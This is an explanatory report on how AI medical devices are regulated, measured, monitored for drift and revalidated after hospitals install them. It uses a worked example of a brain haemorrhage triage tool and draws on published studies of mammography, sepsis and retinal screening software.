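# Oversight of AI medical devices after installation: how they are revalidated and updated, and who is responsible

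## What is an AI medical device, and who is involved once it is in use?

An AI medical device is software that uses a trained model (a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past examples) and legally counts as a medical device because of its medical purpose. Most of the devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised work with medical images. Manufacturers test these products before selling them, and hospitals then use them for years, often on patients and scanners unlike those in the manufacturer's test. Accuracy at a given hospital can be lower than the published figure, or fall later. Rechecking and safely updating an installed device is a separate job from authorising it and involves more parties.

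### What makes software a medical device

Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose (called "intended use" in US law), which is the manufacturer's formal statement of what the software is for, who should use it, on whom and in what setting. For example, a program that measures brain volume for a research study becomes a medical device if its maker sells it for diagnosing dementia.

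EU and UK law ask whether the stated purpose is medical, for instance diagnosing or monitoring disease. US law asks much the same and then exempts certain software under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. One exemption covers software that advises clinicians, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of it. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out the four conditions. Software of this kind escapes device status only if it meets all of them:

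- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a system that measures the body, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

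A tool that flags brain haemorrhage on CT (computed tomography, which builds cross-sectional pictures from X-rays) is a medical device because it analyses an image, no matter how modestly the manufacturer describes its advice.

A score that predicts sepsis, the organ failure that can follow infection, is less obviously a device, because it may use only vital signs and laboratory results from the health record and no images. But Faruq and Deoras class software that detects stroke or sepsis from patient information and raises an alarm as a device, because its output is a specific diagnosis and the clinician has to act on it quickly. The FDA also treats urgent predictions more strictly. It does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does oversee the same tool if it predicts an event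 in the next 24 hours. The FDA's reason is automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, which the agency expects to be worse when there is no time to check.

A language model that summarises a patient's notes may or may not count as a medical device. The FDA guidance, as transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), includes patient summaries such as discharge papers among the functions that can stay outside device regulation if they meet the other conditions. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, so long as only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and a professional reviews and finalises the text. Software that does the same job but also analyses the image is a device, as is software that gives its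 recommendations to patients instead of professionals.

It is still unsettled which functions of generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images, count as medical devices. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, but the paper does not specify which functions count, according to the law firm Covington's briefing, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Some companies are taking their products through the FDA's device process anyway. In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its software for drafting radiology reports had received this designation, which brings priority review but does not permit the company to sell the software.

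### From training to installation

To build the haemorrhage tool, the manufacturer gathers past CT scans, has radiologists mark which ones show bleeding, and trains the model on them. Next comes validation, which means running the finished model on scans from patients whose data was not used in training and checking whether its output is correct.

"The truth" here means the reference standard, which is the best available determination of whether the patient had the condition. For a brain haemorrhage, it might be the majority view of three experienced radiologists. Sepsis has no single decisive test, so a study applies a set of criteria to the patient's record afterwards, and the choice of criteria changes which patients are counted as having had it. For a summary of notes, the nearest equivalent is a clinician's comparison of the summary with the full record to find omissions and invented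 details. Any error in the reference standard affects every accuracy figure calculated from it.

The manufacturer next seeks authorisation, which in the United States comes from the FDA. The FDA has a product category for this sort of tool, which AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* calls radiological computer-assisted triage and notification software. The usual route is the 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Novel devices of low or moderate risk go through the De Novo route. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

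The FDA keeps a public list of the AI devices it has authorised. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230 and cardiovascular medicine, the next largest field, for 154. None of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the count reflects the list's 4 September update, which includes decisions up to 29 June.

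The total may be too low or too high. The agency compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the list is not comprehensive. The list also counts authorisations, so the same product can appear more than once. BrightHeart's View Classifier, for example, appears in May 2025 and again in June under a different submission number. The list does not show how many hospitals, if any, use these devices.

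In the EU, the manufacturer of the haemorrhage tool would apply to a notified body, usually a private company, which examines the technical evidence and the manufacturer's quality system and issues a certificate. In the UK, an approved body does this. Only the lowest-risk devices can skip this step.

A hospital buys the tool and connects it to its image archive. When a patient has a head scan, the software processes it within minutes. If the output crosses a threshold, the scan moves up the radiologist's reading list. The radiologist still reads every scan and makes the diagnosis.

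| Party | Role with the haemorrhage tool |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer (the "provider" in the EU AI Act) | Writes the intended purpose, trains and tests the model, carries legal responsibility for the device, releases new versions |
| Deployer (the hospital or other care organisation) | Installs the tool, decides which scans go to it and who receives the alerts, trains staff |
| Clinician | Reads the scan, accepts or overrides the flag, is usually the first to notice odd behaviour |
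| Regulator (the FDA, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, national authorities in the EU) | Polices the market and can act against unsafe devices; the FDA also authorises them itself |
| Notified body (EU) or approved body (UK) | Certifies the device before sale and audits the manufacturer afterwards |

If a device is built on a general-purpose language model, the company that supplies the model is also involved. Covington reports that the FDA's position is that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, regardless of who made the model.

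The manufacturer knows how the model works and what data went into it, but does not routinely learn what happened to the patients whose scans the model processed. The hospital has those outcomes but usually cannot examine how the model works. Much of the later argument about who should check the device comes from this division of knowledge.

### Measuring accuracy on 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients have head scans, 100 of them have a haemorrhage by the reference standard, and the tool gives these results:

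| | Haemorrhage | No haemorrhage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the scan | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Tool does not flag it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 135, or 67%. One in three alerts that a radiologist at this hospital sees will therefore be false, which readers may not expect from sensitivity and specificity alone.

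Sensitivity and specificity depend on a threshold. Most models produce a score, and someone has chosen the score at which the model flags a case. A lower threshold catches more haemorrhages and raises more false alarms. Discrimination describes how well the score separates patients with the condition from those without it, whatever the threshold. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

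The table allows a rough calculation of the AUC. Pairing each of the 100 haemorrhage patients with each of the 900 others gives 90,000 pairs. In 76,950 of them (90 × 855), the tool flags only the patient with the haemorrhage. In another 12,600, it flags both patients or neither, and each of these ties counts as half. The result is 83,250 out of 90,000, or 0.925. The underlying score also ranks patients within the flagged and unflagged groups, so its AUC would usually be somewhat higher.

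Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should have the condition. Suppose the tool gives every scan it flags a risk of 67%. That is well calibrated in this table, because 90 of the 135 flagged patients had a haemorrhage. If the tool gave them a risk of 90%, it would predict about 122 haemorrhages in that group instead of the actual 90. Its discrimination would not change, because the patients would be ranked in the same order. A model can therefore rank patients well even when its percentages are misleading. Poor calibration matters more for a sepsis score than for a tool that only reorders a reading list.

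Suppose a second hospital uses the same software but scans patients more readily, so only 20 in 1,000 have a haemorrhage. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the tool flags 18 of the 20 patients with a haemorrhage and 49 of the 980 without one. Its positive predictive value drops from 67% to 27%, so the 67% risk that was well calibrated at the first hospital is far too high at the second.

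### Locked and adaptive models

A locked model keeps the same parameters until someone releases a new version, while an adaptive model keeps adjusting its parameters based on the new cases it processes. AI devices can evolve and learn over time, as Mesko describes, but this is probably a poor description of the devices now in hospitals.

The FDA's list doesn't record which devices are locked, so their exact share is hard to establish, but indirect evidence strongly suggests that most are. Many entries carry version numbers, such as Hologic's Genius AI Detection 2.0, and products reappear with new submissions. US rules also leave little room for a device that changes itself, because a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new review. The main exception is a predetermined change control plan. The FDA authorises this plan together with the device, and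 it lists future changes the manufacturer may release without a new submission. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan, and having one does not make a model adaptive. Updating a device therefore nearly always means that the manufacturer releases a new version and the hospital starts using it.

Locking makes the device easier to check, because a test result applies to a known version. The device's accuracy can still change, as in the example of the hospital with fewer haemorrhages.

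### Why one test before sale is not enough

A validation study estimates accuracy for the patients, scanners and reference standard it used. Another hospital may see older patients, scan with different settings, or use the tool on a type of scan that the study did not include. Any of these differences can change sensitivity and specificity themselves, in addition to the effect of a different haemorrhage rate. Even a hospital that matches the study at installation may not match it two years later because of drift, which is change over time in the data a device receives or in how those data relate to the outcome.

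Chance adds to the uncertainty. If a device detects 90 of 100 haemorrhages in a study, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%.

A larger study before sale would narrow that range, and a more varied one would cover more kinds of hospital. The public evidence suggests that many studies are neither large nor varied. Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and the medical literature for 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, and linked only 34 of them to a registered prospective trial. Three had a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. Most of the studies found were observational, with small groups of similar patients. The search could not find unpublished tests that manufacturers had sent to the FDA, so the figures cover only public evidence, which is most of what a hospital has when deciding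 whether to trust a device on its own patients.

Even with better studies before sale, no manufacturer can test a device on next year's patients or on a scanner that the hospital has yet to buy. Covington notes that the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI invites comment on whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for robust monitoring afterwards.

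## How do installed devices lose accuracy, and how often does it happen?

A locked device applies the same calculation to every scan or record, so its accuracy changes only when something around it changes. The hospital may replace a scanner, see different patients or treat them differently, and staff may start responding differently to the alerts. The manufacturer can also release a new version, which changes the calculation. Most of these changes have good documented examples, but nobody knows how often authorised devices lose accuracy.

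Statisticians divide drift into three types, which an expert group hosted by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also uses in its consensus paper, *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift* (2026). Covariate drift is a change in the inputs, target drift is a change in how common the condition is, and concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the condition. One event can cause all three. For example, COVID-19 changed who came to hospital, how many of them had pneumonia, and what a fever was likely to mean.

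### New equipment, tests and record codes

Breast screening offers some of the clearest cases of changed inputs. The UK programme "recalls" a woman for more tests if the two readers who examine her mammogram (a breast X-ray) find something suspicious. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, ran a commercial AI tool on images that one UK region had collected between April 2016 and March 2019. The share of women whom the tool would have recalled roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines, although the tool itself had not changed. The tool needed a separate recall threshold for each version of the machines' software. With those thresholds, it would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers the programme had found at screening.

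*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem that built up over several years. The researchers set the threshold for Google's mammography system using images from 2016, then ran the system in 2023 at two London screening services without using its results in patient care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The system still ranked images well, with an AUC of 0.98 on both the old and the new images, but the threshold no longer suited the new ones. The researchers adjusted it after about two weeks, and the recall rates over the rest of the study were 6.7% and 10%. Newer equipment may partly explain the problem. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic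 machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an earlier model.

Such changes are probably common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 machines, most of the machines in the UK screening programme, and found that image-processing settings differed between machines and that software versions changed over time. The audit did not measure the effect on any AI tool.

Software that reads health records can lose accuracy when laboratory testing changes. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a research model that predicts death within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. In 2015, two of the hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a protein that marks heart damage, with a more sensitive one, and the researchers detected no shift in the data. At another hospital, changes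 in the number of tests for BNP (a hormone that rises in heart failure) and D-dimer (a fragment of dissolving blood clots) lowered the model's AUC by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease. A likely reason is that doctors order a D-dimer test when they suspect a clot, so a model can learn from the mere presence of a result, and what that presence indicates changes when ordering habits do.

Changes to record codes can also reduce a device's accuracy. *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2024) lists new and withdrawn diagnosis codes among the things to monitor once a model is in use. If a sepsis score uses one code to identify chronic kidney disease and the hospital switches to another, the score will be calculated as if patients with the new code had healthy kidneys. The software may well report no error, because many patients' records normally lack the old code.

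### When the condition becomes rarer or more common

Prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, affects positive predictive value even if sensitivity and specificity stay exactly the same. The formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The haemorrhage tool's positive predictive value, which drops from 67% to 27% between two hospitals, can also fall over time at one hospital, for instance if its emergency department starts scanning people with much milder head injuries. Sensitivity is 90% and specificity 95% in every row of the table.

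| Prevalence | Correct flags per 1,000 scans | False flags per 1,000 scans | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 6% | 54 | 47 | 53% |
| 4% | 36 | 48 | 43% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The number of false alerts barely changes, while the number of correct ones drops by four fifths. The tool still separates bleeds from normal scans as well as before, but radiologists at this hospital would see nearly three false alerts for every correct one and might reasonably conclude that it had broken. In practice, sensitivity would probably change too, because milder injuries tend to cause smaller bleeds that are harder to see.

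The same arithmetic applies to devices in use. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease, but only 3.7% of patients had severe disease, so its positive predictive value was 50.7%. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) warn in *High Time for Pathology AI* that predictive values from test sets with extra cases of disease may not apply in routine practice. Our tool, for example, would have a positive predictive value of 95% on a test set in which half the scans showed a haemorrhage.

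### New treatments and changes in how clinicians use the output

A new treatment can change the outcome that the same inputs should predict. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (2022) gives the example of a model that learned to predict death from COVID-19 before vaccines existed. After vaccination, it would greatly overestimate the risk for patients with the same inputs. This example is an illustration, not a measured result, but a review, *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* (2024), reports that a widely used sepsis alert had to be switched off during the pandemic because it could not handle the change in patients.

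Using the device can also change the relation between patient data and outcomes. Suppose a sepsis score flags a patient, the ward gives antibiotics early, and organ failure never develops. In the record this looks like a false alarm, so the score's measured accuracy falls as staff respond to it more effectively. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (2021), a protocol for updating a heart-attack model called T-MACS, gives this as one reason to expect the model's performance to decline.

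Clinicians may also come to ignore a device that raises too many false alarms, or rely so heavily on a usually accurate one that they stop catching its mistakes. In both cases, patients get worse care even though the software's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. An accurate haemorrhage flag is also of little use if it arrives after the radiologist has finalised the report. The consultant Sergey Morozov said at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology (ECR) that AI results sometimes arrive this late (DI Europe, *AI after deployment*).

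### New software versions

Updates are meant to improve a device, and there is usually some evidence that they do. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of the mammography product Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk. The newer version had a higher AUC for the 737 cancers found at screening (0.976 against 0.949) and gave 689 of them a score of 10, compared with 642 for the older version.

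However, the newer version also gave a score of 10 to more examinations of women whom radiologists had recalled but who turned out not to have cancer. Of 3,071 such examinations, 963 scored 10 with the newer version, compared with 774 with the older one. The newer version raised 58 of the screen-detected cancers to a score of 10 but dropped 11 others below it. Among 200 interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, 23 rose to 10 and 24 fell below it.

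A hospital that sends every examination with a score of 10 for extra review would have about 5% more examinations to review after the update, and the new version would miss a few cancers that the old one had caught. All the images came from one model of Siemens machine, so the effect could be larger or smaller on other machines.

### Poor accuracy from the first day

Some devices were never accurate at the hospital in question, so their well-known failures there are not declines. The most famous example is a sepsis model that Epic supplied within its health-record software. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised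 alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, figures that Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) cite as a warning in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Wong and colleagues had no earlier Michigan result to compare with, so their study can't show that the model got worse, although critics often mention it in discussions of drift.

An AI product's accuracy can also depend on which machine took the images. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one commercial AI product, at one threshold, to 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. Sensitivity was 90.5% on both Siemens and GE machines but 65.7% on Philips machines. Only 35 of the cancers were on Philips images, so the true Philips figure could be anywhere from about 48% to 81%. Giving the Philips machines their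 own threshold raised sensitivity to 77.1%, which the researchers still considered poor. An executive at the AI manufacturer told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

Brain haemorrhage tools seem to do somewhat worse in hospitals than in validation studies. A meta-analysis, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025), found that commercial products' sensitivity was 7.7 percentage points lower in clinical use, and their specificity 3.2 points lower. For our tool, that would mean missing about 18 in every 100 haemorrhages instead of 10. The analysis compares studies of different patients and doesn't follow any one hospital over time.

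At ECR 2026, the radiologist Sarah Katharina Herber presented her Mainz team's test of three commercial lung nodule tools on 152 patients with tissue-confirmed diagnoses. The tools generally detected the nodules but differed considerably in judging which were malignant. DI Europe reports that they missed between 70% and 100% of the positive cases in some subgroups. These subgroups were small, so a 100% miss rate could come from a handful of patients. I would not put much weight on those percentages, but the variation between products fits the other evidence.

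A hospital needs a measurement from around the time of installation to tell whether a tool has lost accuracy or was never accurate enough there. If it first checks the haemorrhage tool in year three and finds a sensitivity of 80%, the tool may have lost ten percentage points since installation or may never have reached 90% at that hospital. In the first case, the hospital needs to find out what changed, while in the second, the tool needed a different threshold or did not suit the hospital. Some manufacturers check locally before live use. In the study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), the thresholds for the mammography product Mia were first tuned on past images from the same screening service. The London case shows that even this can fail if the local images are seven years old.

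### Studies that follow a model over time

The early evidence comes from research models. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) used 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models that predict sudden kidney damage, then tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The models' discrimination remained stable, but their calibration worsened as they increasingly overestimated risk. Some of the machine-learning models stayed better calibrated than the regression models.

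The often-quoted figure that 91% of AI models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from weather, transport, finance and hospital operations, and saw degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations. They built the models for the experiment, and none was a medical device that a regulator had authorised for diagnosing patients. The figure therefore shows that degradation is common across many kinds of data, but it doesn't measure what share of medical devices decline.

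*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), the most detailed recent study, followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The table gives the AUC and the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. Leaving aside any general over- or underestimate, a slope of 0.71 means that about 73% of patients given an 80% risk and about 11% of those given a 5% risk have the event.

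| System | AUC before installation | AUC after month 6 | Slope before installation | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from CT and MRI | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

All four systems got worse, although the outpatient system's drop in AUC is small enough that it could be due to chance. In the ward and sepsis systems, calibration worsened within the first six months while AUC barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would have noticed the decline late. In the imaging system, AUC fell more and calibration worsened less.

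Kopanitsa also found that calibration was worse when more inputs were missing, such as recent vital signs or laboratory results that had not yet come back. It found no clear link between the decline and changes in patient demographics in any of the four systems, or changes in how staff responded to alerts in the two systems that recorded this. The association with missing inputs doesn't prove that they caused the decline. The study excluded systems that the organisation had retrained or adjusted. It anonymised the rest, so readers cannot tell whether any of the four is an authorised device.

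The Toronto study gives a more mixed picture. Subasri and colleagues found no overall shift in the data during the COVID-19 pandemic, only a temporary one in April 2020, during the first wave. They also report that updating the model when the data shifted raised its AUC by 0.44 compared with leaving it locked. A gain that large is hard to believe, because the locked model would have had to be close to useless and the updated one close to perfect. The study is better used as evidence that shifts happen and that some do harm than as a measure of how much updating helps.

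The best evidence of good performance long after installation comes from the retinal software in India, an authorised device with the CE mark needed for sale in the EU. It had screened about 600,000 patients by the time of the study by Brant and colleagues. The researchers drew random samples roughly every quarter from 2019 to 2023, and US ophthalmologists graded 4,537 images from 45 sites. For sight-threatening disease, a wider category that also includes diabetic swelling at the centre of the retina, sensitivity was 95.9% and specificity 94.9%, similar to results from earlier studies of the same system. The software graded four severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also leads to a referral, so every patient in the sample with severe disease was still referred.

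This result deserves weight because the sample came from routine use, including rural clinics. But the researchers pooled all the quarters, so good results in the first year could hide a decline in the last. They also kept only images on which all three graders agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. The researchers worked for Google, which developed the system, or for the hospitals that use it.

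### What is known about authorised devices as a group

To measure how often accuracy declines, researchers would need a representative sample of authorised devices, a baseline for each at the hospitals that use it, and repeated checks against a reference standard over several years. None of the studies above comes close to meeting these requirements. They cover products that someone had a reason to examine and could get data on, which could make decline look either more or less common than it is.

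Often there is no baseline against which to measure a loss of accuracy. Abulibdeh and colleagues analysed 1,357 authorised devices and found three with a study of patient outcomes. They identified 34 registered trials, of which 28 had diagnostic accuracy or a similar indirect measure as their main endpoint and nine enrolled fewer than 100 people. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial. The researchers found the trials through the FDA's summaries of each device, so they probably missed trials that began after authorisation.

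Accuracy studies are more common than outcome trials, but many are small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 devices and found that 323 had a reported sample size, with a median of 300. If 30 of 300 patients had the condition and the device detected 27 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. A hospital could therefore later measure a sensitivity of 80% even if the device's true sensitivity had not changed.

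Recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a device, are the other evidence on devices as a group. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the proportion for all 510(k) devices. Such early recalls point more to faults present from the start than to gradual drift.

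Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices among 903, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but the link between clinical studies and recalls was uncertain once the researchers adjusted for other differences. The difference between product types was larger, with recalls for 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software. Among the recalled devices, the most frequently reported problems concerned how people used them.

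Neither study can be used to estimate the rate at which installed devices lose accuracy. Manufacturers recall a product when they find a fault in it, but a haemorrhage tool that loses sensitivity because one hospital bought a new scanner may have no fault that the manufacturer would recognise. Adverse event databases are also incomplete, and a hospital that never compares the tool's flags with a reference standard has no evidence of lost accuracy to report.

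## What steps make up a process for repeated validation and updating?

A hospital can detect and respond to a tool's loss of accuracy only if it measured the tool at the start, repeats the measurement later, and has someone who must act on a bad result. Recurring validation means testing the installed tool against a reference standard on local patients, on a schedule and after defined events. It is one part of a process that runs from installation to retirement.

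Four sets of guidance cover much of that process. The most practical is *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), which the Royal College of Radiologists wrote for UK imaging departments. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, a joint website of UK health regulators, advises NHS organisations that adopt digital tools. The Norwegian Directorate of Health's guide covers purchase through daily operation. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and companies, produced *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025). In their advice on monitoring and updates, none of the four explains how to release a new version in stages or go back to an old one, so a hospital has to work out those steps itself.

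A hypothetical hospital is about to install the haemorrhage tool described earlier. It does 1,000 head CTs a month, 10% of which show a haemorrhage. At its validated sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%, the tool should flag 135 scans in a typical month and miss 10 haemorrhages.

### Before the tool goes live

The process starts with an inventory of the AI devices in use. British radiation regulations have required one since October 2024 for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. The Royal College of Radiologists lists the five required entries: the software company, the brand name, the current version, the year of first installation and the year the current version went live. The hospital should record exact dates, not just years, because if false alerts rise in May, staff need to know whether a new version arrived in April or in June. It should also record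 the tool's threshold, the scanners that send it images and the patients it is meant for. The inventory will still go out of date if the manufacturer can update the software remotely without the department knowing.

The clinical director then names an owner and a deputy, who can keep the checks going if the owner leaves. The College asks departments to designate one person for monitoring and to set up regular reports to the clinical director. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Understanding post-market surveillance of medical devices* also advises clearly identifying a person to collect data and send them to the manufacturer. The opinion article *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (Awais and Rehman, 2026) suggests a starting team of a radiologist, someone from IT, a medical physicist, a quality and safety lead and a contact at the manufacturer. The record of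 this step is a page of names and duties. The Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Handover with operational and management plan* requires all roles to be in place, and testing and training to be complete, before the operational team takes over.

The owner next arranges a local acceptance test to set the baseline. The Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Clinical validation* warns that a CE mark does not guarantee good performance on a hospital's own patients, equipment and protocols. The example hospital runs the tool on its 2,000 most recent head CTs, because old scans would make a poor baseline, as the two London breast-screening services found. Radiologists have rechecked the scans and found haemorrhages in 200. The tool flags 180 of these and falsely flags 90 of the other 1,800. This matches the published figures, although the true local sensitivity could be anywhere from about 85% to 93%.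 The acceptance report states the version, threshold, scanners, dates, reference standard and results, and the hospital keeps the scans as a fixed test set for later use.

A test on stored scans cannot show whether every new head CT reaches the tool, or how quickly the result comes back. The hospital therefore runs the tool on live scans for a month without showing clinicians its output. The College calls this shadow mode, and recommends starting with it in its sample audit for a tool that detects pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). The audit also calculates an "enhanced detection rate", which is the number of cases that the radiologists' reports missed but the tool correctly flagged, divided by all confirmed cases. If 100 haemorrhages are confirmed and the head CT tool catches one that the report missed, the rate is 1%.

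The silent month also shows which scans the tool skips. In a hypothetical case from the College, a child with a brain haemorrhage had a CT at a hospital whose triage tool did not cover children. The radiographer noticed the abnormality but assumed the tool would flag it, and the report came several hours late. The department kept the tool for adults and set its system to move every child's head CT to the top of the list.

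The last document to prepare before live use is the monitoring plan, which sets out the measures, the schedule, the subgroups and the triggers. The College groups the measures under people (whether staff use the tool as intended), process (whether the tool processes all the right images promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate). The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US nonprofit, says a plan needs at least a defined schedule, named measures in an agreed format and thresholds that trigger action. Plans often fail because they list measures without specifying who will look at them or what results would matter.

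The example hospital counts flags, unprocessed scans and delays every month and audits accuracy every quarter. The audit follows the College's method for larger audits, in which software searches the radiologists' reports for haemorrhages, leaving out phrases such as "no haemorrhage", and compares them with the tool's output. A radiologist then reviews the disagreements. A quarter's 3,000 scans should produce about 165 disagreements, of which 135 are false flags and 30 are missed haemorrhages. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes a little over eight hours. The method cannot find a haemorrhage that both the tool and the radiologist missed, so it makes sensitivity look slightly better than it is.

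### Warning limits, stop limits and the off switch

A warning limit obliges the owner to investigate while the tool stays in use. A stop limit obliges a named person to suspend the tool until someone has found the cause. The example hospital might choose these:

| Measure | Baseline | Warning limit | Stop limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 135 a month | Below 110 or above 160 a month | None for 48 hours |
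| Sensitivity over a quarter | 90% | Below 86% | Below 80% |
| Specificity over a quarter | 95% | Below 94% | Below 85% |

The warning limits are set just outside ordinary chance variation, so if nothing changes, the monthly count would leave its range about once every four or five years. The 48-hour limit catches technical faults. The tool normally raises about nine flags in two days, so if it raises none, something has almost certainly broken.

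The stop limits for sensitivity and specificity are clinical judgements about when the tool does more harm than good. An unflagged haemorrhage waits in the ordinary queue, as it would without the tool, but it may wait longer behind false flags, or a radiologist may look at the scan less carefully because the tool did not flag it. Very tight stop limits could also harm patients, because when the tool is suspended, those it would have moved up the list wait longer.

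The College leaves thresholds to local governance meetings but gives an example. If disagreement between radiologists and the pneumothorax tool rose from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, the department could review the affected cases and temporarily monitor all detections more closely. An 8% limit on total disagreement would work badly for the head CT tool, which normally disagrees with the radiologists on 5.5% of scans (45 false flags and 10 missed haemorrhages in 1,000). The tool could miss 35 haemorrhages a month, a sensitivity of 65%, before total disagreement reached 8%. Counting flags is no better at revealing missed cases, because if sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the monthly count would drop only from 135 to 125, well within its normal range. The hospital needs a separate limit for missed haemorrhages, which it can apply only if it does the audit.

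Someone must also have the authority to act on the limits. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, said in November 2026 that hospitals should decide who has this authority before introducing a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three decisions: overriding the device immediately, suspending it across a unit, and judging it safe to bring back.

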